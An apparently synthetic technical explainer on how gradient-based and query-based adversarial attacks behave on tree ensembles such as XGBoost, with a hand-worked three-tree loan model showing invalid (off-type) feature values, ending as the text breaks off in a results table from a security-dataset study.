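# Gradient-based attacks on tree ensembles and the invalid feature values they produce

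## Tree ensembles, attacks that follow gradients, and feature types

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees, the latter usually built with the libraries XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. People use them mostly on tabular data, which comes as rows with named columns, such as credit applications, insurance claims and network logs. In an adversarial attack on such a model, the attacker starts from a real row and looks for a small change that makes the prediction wrong. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud detector that lets a fraudulent transaction through when the amount changes from 100 euros to 101.

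Most well-known attacks come from work on image classifiers, which are neural networks. Many of them follow a gradient, and a tree ensemble has no useful gradient. They also treat the input as a point in continuous space, which is roughly right for pixels but not for a column that counts late payments.

### How a tree ensemble computes its output

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold. In the notation of *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020), an input $x$ goes to the left child if $x_j \le \eta$ and to the right child otherwise, where $x_j$ is the feature and $\eta$ the threshold. The comparisons continue until the input reaches a leaf, and the tree outputs the number stored there. The input's distance from each threshold does not affect the output. If a tree's only threshold on late payments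 is 2.5, an applicant with three late payments and one with thirty get the same output if they agree on every other feature.

An ensemble of $K$ trees with two possible answers returns the sign of the sum:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{K} f_t(x)\Big)$$

Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain in the sum of the previous ones. A random forest grows each tree independently on a random resample of the data, then averages the trees' outputs or takes a vote. This difference hardly matters to an attacker, because sums and averages of step functions are also step functions.

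The path to a leaf is a list of inequalities, so the inputs that reach the leaf fill a box. Suppose a leaf in one tree requires more than 2.5 late payments and an income of at most 40 (thousand), and a leaf in a second tree requires at most 6.5 late payments and an income above 20. The inputs that reach both have late payments in (2.5, 6.5] and income in (20, 40]. Intersecting the boxes of one leaf from each of the $K$ trees gives a cell, which is a box where every tree keeps the same leaf and the ensemble's output is therefore constant. With $N$ leaves per tree there are up to $N^K$ cells, but many combinations of leaves have contradictory inequalities and describe no region.

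The gradient is zero inside a cell and undefined on the wall between two cells with different outputs, where the function jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the usual gradient-based attacks do not apply. They also cite a 2015 proof that finding the smallest change that flips a tree ensemble's prediction is NP-complete in general, so nobody expects a fast exact method for large models.

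### What counts as a small change

The standard definition comes from images. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example $x'$ satisfies

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a distance. Three distances are common. L1 adds up the absolute changes of all features. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance. L-infinity is the largest change to any single feature, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows every feature to move by 0.1 at once. If an attack lowers late payments by 3 and raises income by 4, the L1 distance is 7, the L2 distance 5 and the L-infinity distance 4.

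Some attacks fix a perturbation budget and search within it, while others look for the closest adversarial example they can find. Their results are hard to compare because the first kind gives a success rate and the second gives a distance.

All these distances depend on units. If income is measured in euros instead of thousands of euros, the 4 above becomes 4,000 and outweighs all the other differences, so experimenters usually rescale the columns first, often to the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling hides a column's type. For example, a count from 0 to 40 becomes a multiple of 0.025, but nothing in the rescaled array marks 0.03 as impossible.

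### Attacks sorted by what they need

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access: the whole model (white-box), its output scores (score-based), or only the predicted label (decision-based). The level of access doesn't determine whether an attack follows a gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues call score-based and decision-based attacks gradient-free, meaning that they compute no gradient from the model's internals. The term can mislead, because several of these attacks estimate a gradient from the model's outputs.

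The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) need a computed gradient. FGSM takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the correct label. PGD takes many smaller steps and, after each, projects the result back into the budget. On a tree ensemble the gradient inside a cell is zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the step leaves the row where it was.

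Three score-based attacks come up often:

- ZOO (Zeroth Order Optimization), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built for neural networks, estimates the gradient one feature at a time by a finite difference.
- NES (natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted for attacks, estimates the gradient from scores at random points around the input and passes the estimate to PGD.
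- Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, makes random changes and keeps one only if it lowers the loss. It estimates no gradient.

ZOO's estimate for feature $i$ is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $f$ is now the attack's loss, computed from the model's scores, $e_i$ changes only feature $i$, and $h = 0.0001$ in all the published experiments. For a smooth function the error shrinks with $h^2$. In a tree ensemble the two scores are identical unless a threshold lies between $x_i - h$ and $x_i + h$, and a whole number is seldom that close to one. Cost is not the obstacle on tables. The image network that ZOO's designers discuss has 268,203 input values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and for that reason ZOO picks features at random, singly or in small batches. A table with 30 columns needs 60.

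NES is less local than ZOO. It draws random directions $u_i$ from a Gaussian, scores the points $x + \sigma u_i$ and $x - \sigma u_i$, and averages the directions weighted by the difference in score. This approximates the gradient of the average score over a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ centered on $x$. That average is a smooth function of $x$ even when the model is a step function, so in principle NES can estimate a useful gradient on trees. In practice, if $\sigma$ is so small that nearly all the samples stay inside the starting cell, the estimate is zero or close to it, as with ZOO.

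Square Attack uses no gradients. Its L-infinity version moves features by the full budget, to $x_i + \epsilon$ or $x_i - \epsilon$, so its steps have a fair chance of crossing a threshold. (The squares are patches of neighbouring pixels, chosen to suit convolutional networks, and have no counterpart in a table, where column order is arbitrary.) But the attack can return values that the data cannot hold. With a budget of 0.6, for example, it changes a count of 3 to 2.4 or 3.6.

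An attacker who sees only labels cannot tell whether a change has brought the score closer to the boundary. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore starts from an input that the model already misclassifies. It proposes random steps that bring this input closer to the original and rejects any that would make the model classify it correctly. The attack neither computes nor estimates a gradient. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes it as a random walk on the decision boundary.

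HopSkipJump also works at the boundary, but it estimates a direction. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search. It then queries the model for labels at many random points on a small sphere around that point and averages their directions, with a plus sign where the label is wrong (the attacker's goal) and a minus sign where it is right. It steps along that average and searches for the boundary again. The proofs in the HopSkipJump paper assume a score function that is twice differentiable, with a gradient that stays away from zero on the boundary. A tree ensemble satisfies neither condition, so the convergence guarantee is lost. The procedure still runs because it needs only labels, and if the boundary near the point is a single flat surface, the average tends to point straight across it. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks of this family to get stuck on trees, whose decision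 boundary is rugged, with many corners.

An attacker can also work around a tree ensemble's lack of gradients by training a substitute model, such as a neural network, and attacking it with FGSM or PGD. In this kind of transfer attack, the resulting examples may also fool the tree ensemble, depending on how similar the two models are.

### Feature types and the ways to violate them

Tabular columns come in a handful of types:

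- Real: any number in some range, such as a temperature.
- Integer: whole numbers only, such as a count of late payments.
- Boolean: 0 or 1, such as whether the applicant owns a home.
- Categorical: one value from a fixed set with no order, such as occupation.
- One-hot group: a set of 0/1 columns that encodes one categorical feature, with exactly one column equal to 1. With three occupations, the second is [0, 1, 0].

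*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a one-hot group can be invalid. A column can hold a value other than 0 or 1, as in [0.3, 0.7, 0], more than one column can be active, as in [1, 1, 0], or no column can be active, as in [0, 0, 0]. The last case is debatable because all zeros can also mean that the input omitted the feature, but an attack cannot distinguish the two, and Silva and colleagues count it as invalid.

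The distances above work poorly for one-hot groups. A change from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] has a distance of 2 in L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity, whichever categories are involved. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that changing a numeric feature can often fool the model at a much smaller L2 distance, so a budget that suits the numeric columns is too small to change the categorical ones. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attack can only leave a one-hot group unchanged or make it off-type.

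An off-type example is an adversarial example with a value that its feature's type forbids, such as 2.49 late payments. The term is not standard. Researchers usually write "invalid", "illegal" or "unrealistic", but those words often cover two other faults. One is a range violation, such as an age of 130, which is an integer but higher than any customer's age. The other is a broken relation between features. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, so an attack that changes only the total produces an impossible row, even though each value is plausible by itself.

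Each kind of violation needs a different repair. Rounding can fix a type violation and clipping can fix a range violation, but fixing a broken relation requires a calculation across columns. Rounding can also break a relation that held before. For example, two debts of 10.4 add up to a total of 20.8, but rounding all three numbers gives two debts of 10 and a total of 21.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also treat mutability as a constraint. It limits which features the attacker can change and is separate from whether the row is valid. For example, an attacker may be unable to change a date of birth, even to another valid date.

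### What the software does with an off-type value

Tree ensembles usually process invalid feature values without any warning. If a node tests whether a feature is at most 2.5, an invalid value such as 2.49 passes the test, the input goes left, and the model returns a score. The evaluation code may not check for invalid values either. Silva and colleagues report that published evaluations still count invalid examples when they measure a model's robustness.

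CatBoost is a partial exception. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, ran the three main boosting libraries on 16 datasets with at least one categorical column. XGBoost and LightGBM scored the floating-point arrays they received, but CatBoost's `cat_features` interface, through which the user declares which columns are categorical, rejected them. It seems to check the array rather than the values in it, because the results have no CatBoost figure for the unperturbed data either. If so, a clean 1.0 would fail just as 0.63 would. Most of the study's perturbations altered the labelled data that the models learned from, so the finding is about the interface, not attacks at prediction time. The check also covers only columns declared as categorical. In a numeric column, CatBoost compares a value such as 2.49 with its thresholds as the other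 libraries do, so fractions also pass in one-hot columns declared as numeric.

Whether invalid feature values matter depends on what the attack is meant to show. A bank's program computes an applicant's number of late payments by counting missed due dates, so the value can't be 2.49. A real attacker changes features indirectly, by paying a bill or splitting a transaction. An adversarial example with a value of the wrong type may therefore show how the model behaves as a mathematical function, even though the model could never receive that input in practice.

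Sometimes a valid adversarial example is close to the invalid one. Suppose an applicant has 3 late payments and the attack finds an adversarial example at 2.49, just below a threshold of 2.5. If the model has no other threshold from 2 to 2.5, then 2 late payments gives the same wrong prediction, and the only error is that the attack reported a distance of 0.51 instead of 1. But if another tree has a threshold at exactly 2, an input with 2 late payments goes left there and one with 2.49 goes right, so the example lies in a cell that runs from just above 2 to 2.5. That cell contains no whole number, so no applicant will ever receive the model's output for it, although an attack can find an example there.

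## A three-tree loan model worked by hand

A model with three trees and three features is small enough to check every number by hand. This one scores loan applications from the number of late payments $a$ (an integer), the yearly income $b$ in thousands (a real number) and whether the applicant has a guarantor, $g$ (0 or 1). Each tree tests one feature:

- Late payments: −0.6 if $a$ is below 2.5, otherwise +0.4.
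- Income: +0.3 if $b$ is below 32, otherwise −0.3.
- Guarantor: +0.2 if $g$ is below 0.5, otherwise −0.4.

The bank adds the three numbers to get a score and rejects the application if the score is positive. The applicant has 3 late payments, an income of 30 and no guarantor, written (3, 30, 0). The score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bank rejects the application.

"Below" means strictly below here, so a value equal to a threshold goes right. Under the ≤ rule of Zhang and colleagues, it would go left. The rules differ only for such values, but these can be common when features are whole numbers.

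The three thresholds cut the input space into eight cells, with these scores:

| | Income below 32, no guarantor | Income 32 or more, no guarantor | Income below 32, guarantor | Income 32 or more, guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments 2.5 or more | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Late payments below 2.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

The bank accepts everyone with fewer than 2.5 late payments. It also accepts people with more late payments if they have both a guarantor and an income of at least 32. For this applicant the smallest valid change is one late payment fewer, an L2 distance of 1. In continuous space the accepting region is only 0.5 away. (All distances here are in raw units.)

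### A finite difference depends on its step

ZOO applies its finite differences to a loss. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, Chen and colleagues define it as

$$\max\{\log F_{\text{current}}(x) - \max_{\text{other}} \log F_{\text{other}}(x),\; -\kappa\}$$

where $F$ is the model's probability for a label and $\kappa$ sets a floor. If the loan model turns its score $f$ into a rejection probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-f})$, the difference of the two logarithms is $f$ itself. Apart from the floor, then, ZOO's loss is the score in the table. The calculations below ignore the floor. With $\kappa = 0$, every accepted case would count as 0 instead of its negative score, and the jump at 2.5 late payments would be 0.9 instead of 1.

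The central difference in late payments is

$$D_a(h) = \frac{f(3+h,\,30,\,0) - f(3-h,\,30,\,0)}{2h} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } h \le 0.5 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{2h} & \text{if } h > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The upper probe always scores 0.9. The lower probe scores 0.9 until it passes 2.5, and −0.1 after that. From then on, the numerator stays at 1 while the denominator grows with $h$, so the estimate is 0.83 at $h = 0.6$ and 0.5 at $h = 1$ for the same model and the same applicant. The model has no slope here for a shorter step to approach, so the estimate mostly reflects the attacker's choice of $h$.

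The other features have their own distances to a threshold, 2 for income and 0.5 for the guarantor column, so the direction of the estimated gradient changes with the step as well:

| Step $h$ | Late payments | Income | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

At $h = 0.5$ the estimate points only towards getting a guarantor, which would not change the decision. Because the comparison is strict, a probe at exactly 2.5 late payments stays on the rejecting side, while a probe at exactly 0.5 in the guarantor column crosses its threshold. At $h = 0.6$ late payments dominate the estimate. Income enters it only when $h$ reaches 2.

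ZOO's published step of 0.0001 gives zero everywhere, and nothing later in the algorithm recovers from that. The faster of its two variants feeds the estimates to Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and then moves the feature by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat v + \epsilon}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for the averages having started at 0. If every estimate is 0, both averages stay at 0 and so does the update. ZOO's other variant uses Newton's method, which also needs the curvature:

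$$\frac{f(x + he_i) - 2f(x) + f(x - he_i)}{h^2}$$

This is 0 too, and when the curvature is zero or negative, the algorithm takes a plain gradient step, which here has length 0. ZOO also adds a penalty for the squared distance from the original row. When $x$ is the original row, the penalty is the same at $x + h$ and $x - h$, so it cancels.

Rescaling doesn't make the attack work. If late payments range from 0 to 40 and the attacker rescales them to between 0 and 1, the distance to the threshold shrinks from 0.5 to 0.0125, which is still 125 times ZOO's step.

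A longer step $h$ does move the applicant. Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, so its first update has a length of about $\eta$ whether the estimate was 0.83 or 0.25. The choice of $h$ therefore mostly determines which features move at all. With $h = 0.6$, $\eta = 0.1$, no distance penalty and only late payments allowed to change, the first five updates give 2.9, 2.8, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.5, and the sixth gives 2.4, which the bank accepts. The gradient estimate worked, but the result is off-type because the update rule doesn't restrict late payments to whole numbers.

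With $h = 1$, the two probes are 4 and 2 late payments, both valid. The probe at 2 scores −0.1, so it is already the adversarial example the attacker wants, but ZOO would use its score only to compute a slope. On a model this small, checking the probes' labels works better than following the gradient computed from them.

### Averaging over random directions

NES replaces the fixed steps with random ones. In the algorithm of Ilyas and colleagues, the estimate from $n$ Gaussian directions $u_i$ is

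$$\frac{1}{2ns}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x + s u_i) - f(x - s u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

with $s$ for the width of the sampling (they write $\sigma$, and use the probability of a label where this example uses the score). Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, shows that the mean of this estimator is the exact gradient of the averaged function

$$f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\, f(x + s u)$$

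The one-sided version, which divides $f(x + su) - f(x)$ by $s$, has the same mean. His error bounds assume a function without jumps, so they don't apply to trees. The gradient formula still holds for trees because its derivation moves $x$ out of $f$ and into the Gaussian density, which is smooth regardless of $f$.

For late payments the average is easy to write down. The income and guarantor trees don't test $a$, so they contribute a constant. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ for its density, the late-payments tree contributes

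$$-0.6\,P(a + su < 2.5) + 0.4\,P(a + su \ge 2.5) = -0.6 + \Phi\!\left(\frac{a - 2.5}{s}\right)$$

The derivative with respect to $a$, at $a = 3$, is

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{s}\right)$$

For a jump of size $J$ at distance $d$, the same steps give $\frac{J}{s}\varphi(d/s)$. The last column of the table below gives the share of sampled pairs in which one of the two points crosses 2.5 late payments.

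| Width $s$ | Slope, late payments | Slope, income | Slope, guarantor | Pairs that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000015 | practically 0 | −0.000009 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −0.00016 | −0.29 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.073 | −0.12 | 80% |

An attacker with $s = 0.1$ would never see the slope of 0.000015, because it is the average of a great many zeros and a few large numbers. A run with 100 pairs almost always returns exactly 0. In the very rare run where a pair crosses, that pair adds at least 25 to the sum before the division by $n$.

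Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero shows that the slope is largest when $s$ equals the distance to the threshold, here 0.5. The attacker doesn't know that distance, and no single width suits every feature. At $s = 0.5$ the slope for income is much smaller than the sampling noise. PGD uses only the sign of each component of the estimated gradient, so it moves income as far as the other features, in a nearly random direction. With a step of 0.6 the next point is (2.4, 30.6, 0.6) or (2.4, 29.4, 0.6). Both score −0.7, so the attack succeeds, but two values in each point don't match their feature's type.

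Wide sampling therefore recovers a signal from a step function. It smooths only the attacker's average and leaves the model unchanged, unlike the method that replaces each comparison inside the trees with a sigmoid. But a Gaussian sample is practically never a whole number, so every query has a fractional number of late payments and a guarantor value that is neither 0 nor 1. At $s = 2$, about 7% of the samples also have a negative number of late payments. A bank that checked its inputs for type would refuse every query, leaving the attacker with no estimate.

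*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the one-sided estimator on an ensemble of tree models and differentiable models. Its attack, ETA, trains this ensemble as a substitute for the target detector. ETA samples only in selected features and, after each step, projects the row back into the region that network traffic allows. The projection keeps rows with off-type or otherwise invalid values out of the next step, but the points sampled around each row can still be invalid. The mixed ensemble also hides the problem with trees, because when the sampling is narrow, the trees add nothing to the differences and the estimate is just the gradient of the differentiable members. ETA's average success rate of 70% is therefore hard to read as evidence that the estimator works on trees, although it may work.

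### Binary search between two valid rows

Decision-based attacks see only "accept" or "reject", and they start from a case that the bank accepts. Let that be (0, 40, 1), an applicant with no late payments, an income of 40 and a guarantor. HopSkipJump draws a straight line between the two rows and searches it for the point where the label changes. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the rejected applicant, the line is at

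$$(3 - 3t,\; 30 + 10t,\; t)$$

Late payments drop below 2.5 when $t$ passes 1/6. Income reaches 32 at $t = 0.2$, and the guarantor column reaches 0.5 at $t = 0.5$. The label changes at the first of these crossings, so a fine search ends just past $t = 1/6$. Ten halvings give (2.499, 31.67, 0.167).

Only the two ends of the line are valid rows. The guarantor column equals $t$, so it is a fraction everywhere between them. Late payments are whole there only at $t = 1/3$ and $t = 2/3$. The same holds for any two rows that differ in a Boolean column, whichever accepted case the attacker picks. One-hot groups have the same problem. For example, the point halfway between [0, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0] is [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Clipping to the allowed range, which Chen and colleagues apply by default in HopSkipJump, does not change these values because they are already inside the range.

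The published tolerance would stop the search earlier on such a small table. For L2, the HopSkipJump paper sets it to $d^{-3/2}$, where $d$ is the number of features. That is about 0.19 for three features and 0.006 for 30. With three features, the search tries $t = 0.5$ (accepted), 0.25 (accepted) and 0.125 (rejected). The remaining interval is 0.125 wide, which is below the tolerance, so the search returns $t = 0.25$, the row (2.25, 32.5, 0.25).

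### Estimating the direction of the boundary

From the point on the boundary, HopSkipJump samples $B$ unit vectors $u_b$ uniformly on a sphere and averages them by label:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is +1 if the bank accepts the sampled row and −1 if it rejects it, and $\delta$ is the radius. The algorithm actually uses a slightly different form,

$$\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x + \delta u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\,u_b$$

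where $\bar\phi$ is the average label in the batch. The binary search always stops a little inside the accepted side, so more than half of the labels tend to be +1, and subtracting the average removes much of the noise that this imbalance creates. The batch starts at 100 samples and grows with the square root of the iteration number.

The point (2.5, 31.67, 0.167) lies on the threshold at 2.5 late payments. If the radius is below 0.47, the sphere touches no other threshold that affects the label, and the expected average is (−0.5, 0, 0), straight towards fewer late payments. This is the right direction, and the attack finds it using only labels, even though the model is a step function. It can do so because it samples around a point on the threshold, where half of the samples fall on each side however small the sphere is. ZOO starts in the middle of a cell and has to reach a threshold first.

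The paper's rule sets the radius to the distance between the original row and the latest accepted row, divided by $d$. In this example that is 10.49 / 3, or about 3.5, which is large. At that radius, the sphere reaches the corner where higher income and a guarantor together change the decision, and the expected average tilts to about (−0.40, 0.11, 0.11), which still points mostly in the right direction.

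The first step follows the untilted direction for 1.75, the current distance from the applicant, and reaches 0.75 late payments. The bank accepts that, so the attack searches the line back to the applicant and arrives at (2.5, 30.37, 0.04), which reduces the distance to 0.62. Further rounds bring the distance closer to 0.5, the smallest possible in continuous space. The guarantor value shrinks towards 0 without reaching it, so the final row still has two off-type values.

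A different starting case can trap the attack. Suppose the original is (3, 40, 1), an accepted applicant who also has three late payments. Late payments don't change on the line to (3, 30, 0), and the search settles on the corner at (3, 32, 0.5), 2.06 from the original. Every small move from there either leaves the accepting region or increases the distance. The better solution, at 2.5 late payments, is half a unit away along that feature, so a sphere with a radius below 0.5 doesn't reach it. With three features the radius is at least 0.69, and 14% or more of the samples fall below 2.5 late payments, which is enough to shift the estimate towards them. If the table had 27 more columns that the model ignores, the radius would start at 0.34 and the attack would stay in the corner. In their 2020 paper on tree ensembles, Zhang and colleagues draw a similar two-feature case, in which a decision-based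 attack misses a closer solution because the path to it along the boundary first leads away from the original.

### Differentiating a distance instead of a score

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, also work from labels alone, and they use finite differences with a very short step. They point out that differences of the label itself are useless, since a small change to the input rarely changes it. So they pick another function to differentiate. For a direction $\theta$, let $R(\theta)$ be the distance from the original row to the nearest misclassified point in that direction. A binary search along the ray measures it. The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest $R$, using the estimate

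$$\frac{R(\theta + \beta u) - R(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

with a random Gaussian vector $u$ and $\beta = 0.005$, averaged over 20 vectors.

In the loan model this function has a real slope. As long as the ray leaves the rejecting region through the wall at 2.5 late payments,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{0.5\,\|\theta\|}{|\theta_a|}$$

where $\theta_a$ is the late-payments component. Towards (0, 40, 1) the direction is (−3, 10, 1) and $R$ is 1.7480. If the income component grows from 10 to 10.005, $R$ grows to 1.7488. The score would not have changed at all for such a small step. The distance does, because a ray that meets a flat wall at a slightly different angle travels a slightly different length. The attacker's binary search has to be accurate to well below 0.0008 for the difference to show, so the short step costs more queries per measurement. Descent then turns the ray away from income and the guarantor,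 towards (−1, 0, 0), where $R$ is 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues describe $R$ as usually continuous, illustrate this with a small boosted-tree model, and report adversarial examples for boosted trees within 30,000 queries. In larger ensembles, $R$ can jump if part of the accepting region is a small box, because a ray that just misses the box continues to a wall farther away. Their convergence proof assumes a smooth boundary, which trees lack. Still, the example shows that a short finite difference can work on a tree ensemble if the attacker applies it to a quantity that varies within a cell. The result is still off-type because the best point along any ray lies right at a wall, and this wall is at 2.5.

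### What rounding does to the result

The simplest repair is to round late payments to the nearest whole number after the attack. Whether the prediction stays flipped depends on where the thresholds are. Three versions of the model, each with income fixed at 30 and guarantor at 0, illustrate this.

With the threshold at 2.5, the attack returns 2.49 and rounding gives 2. Both score −0.1, so the flip survives.

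If the threshold moves to 3, the tree gives −0.6 below 3 and +0.4 otherwise. Every whole number gets the same score as before, so the two models are indistinguishable on valid data. An attack that stops just below the threshold now returns 2.99. Rounding turns this into 3 and the score goes back to 0.9, so an evaluation that rounds and then re-tests would count the applicant as robust, even though 2 late payments would have worked. Rounding in the direction of the change, down for a lowered value and up for a raised one, finds this attack.

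This version also changes ZOO's gradient estimate. The applicant's feature value equals the threshold, so even a step of 0.0001 crosses it, and the central difference is 1 / 0.0002 = 5,000. ZOO detects this jump only because the threshold is a whole number, which is also when ordinary rounding is most likely to undo the flip.

Under strict comparison, a whole-number threshold causes this problem only for attacks that lower a value. An attack that raises late payments from 2 crosses the threshold at 3.00, which rounds to 3 and stays across. Under the ≤ rule, only attacks that raise a value have the problem. Raising late payments from 3 crosses at 3.01, which rounds back to 3, while lowering them from 4 crosses at exactly 3, which rounding leaves unchanged.

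For the last version, replace the late-payments tree with two trees. One gives −0.8 below 3 and +0.2 otherwise. The other gives +0.8 below 2.5 and +0.2 otherwise. The remaining trees still add 0.5, so the total is:

- below 2.5 late payments: −0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.5, rejected
- from 2.5 up to, but not including, 3: −0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.1, accepted
- 3 or more: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.9, rejected

The bank accepts only when the number of late payments falls in an interval that contains no whole number. An attack can land on 2.7, but rounding to 2 or 3 undoes the flip. A finite difference with whole-number steps doesn't help either. At $h = 1$ it gives (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2, which suggests lowering late payments, but the score stays at 0.5 all the way down to 0 late payments.

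| Thresholds on late payments | Value from the attack | After ordinary rounding | Valid count that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.49, accepted | 2, accepted | 2 |
| 3 | 2.99, accepted | 3, rejected | 2 |
| 2.5 and 3 | 2.7, accepted | 3, rejected | none |

If the other features may also change, a valid solution exists in the last version. Two late payments and a guarantor give −0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, at a distance of 1.41. Rounding (2.7, 30, 0) cannot produce this row because the guarantor value is already a valid 0, so the attacker has to search again among valid rows.

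### Where training puts the thresholds

Which of these cases arises depends on how the training algorithm places a threshold between two observed values. Google's *Exact splitter for binary classification with numerical features* describes the textbook method, which sorts a feature's values and tests the midpoints between consecutive ones. In scikit-learn (2026), the function that computes a threshold takes the sorted values and the positions on either side of the split, which is consistent with that method.

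When the values of a count feature have no gaps, the thresholds fall at the midpoints 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. Ordinary rounding then keeps the flip if the attack stops close to the threshold. The threshold for a Boolean column is 0.5, so rounding keeps the flip there too.

Gaps in a node's data change this. A node deep in a tree receives only some of the rows, and a random forest also resamples them. If a node contains applicants with two and four late payments but none with three, the midpoint is 3. Another tree, with applicants who have three, may split at 2.5. So the midpoint rule alone can produce both the whole-number threshold that makes rounding fail and the pair of thresholds with no whole number between them. Such pairs are probably common in large ensembles, which have many nodes with few rows, though most will shift the score too little to change a decision.

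LightGBM and XGBoost's histogram mode group a feature's values into bins and split only at the bin edges. Edges halfway between whole numbers behave like midpoints, but edges that coincide with data values put the thresholds on whole numbers, where ordinary rounding loses flips in one direction. Because versions and settings differ, it helps to print the trained model's thresholds and check whether the library compares with < or ≤ before rounding anything.

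## Finite-difference attacks on XGBoost in four security datasets

In the loan model, ZOO's published step size never reached a threshold, so the attack never changed the applicant's feature values. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, report a similar failure on trained XGBoost models. They attacked random forests and XGBoost with ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on four computer security datasets. ZOO barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy on three of them, while Square Attack cut it by more than half on all four. They conclude that ZOO makes XGBoost look far more robust than it is, and that Square Attack reveals its "genuine vulnerability". Their results support the warning about ZOO, but give much less support to their explanation of why it fails or their claim that the vulnerability is genuine.

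### Data, budgets and the Robustness Index

The four datasets are:

- Phishing: 10,000 web pages with 48 features, half of them phishing pages.
- UNSW-NB15: 82,332 network traffic records with 43 features. Three of these were text fields, such as the protocol, which became whole-number codes.
- NF-ToN-IoT: a balanced sample of 40,000 traffic flows with 10 features.
- HIKARI-2021: a balanced sample of 20,000 flows of encrypted traffic with 83 features.

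Rajhans and Khawarey standardised every feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They evaluated the attacks at ten L-infinity budgets, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.3. At the largest budget, an attack could change each feature by up to 0.3 of its standard deviation.

The Robustness Index (RI) condenses the ten results into one number. The same two researchers introduced it in a study of neural networks, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). It is the accuracy under attack, averaged over the budgets:

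$$RI = \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

They approximate the integral with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the two end points half the weight of the others. The unattacked accuracy at budget 0 counts for 1/18 of the index, so even an attack that flipped every row at the smallest nonzero budget would leave a score of about 0.05. An index of 0.5 can describe a model that is right half the time at every budget, or one that is nearly perfect up to 0.15 and always wrong beyond it.

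On Phishing and UNSW-NB15, both model types had 200 trees, with a maximum depth of 12 for the random forest and 6 for XGBoost. On the other two datasets, they had 100 trees, with maximum depths of 8 and 5 respectively.

The attacks got different numbers of queries. At each of its 20 steps, ZOO queried the model once per feature plus once more, for a total of 980 queries per row and budget on Phishing and 1,680 on HIKARI-2021. Square Attack had 150 queries. HopSkipJump ran for 8 iterations with 20 sampled directions each, which took 160 queries plus those for its binary searches. ZOO did worst on XGBoost despite having the most queries, which strengthens the case against it. HopSkipJump might have done better with more queries, since the published algorithm starts with 100 directions.

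### The scores

The table gives the accuracy without an attack and the Robustness Index under each attack. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
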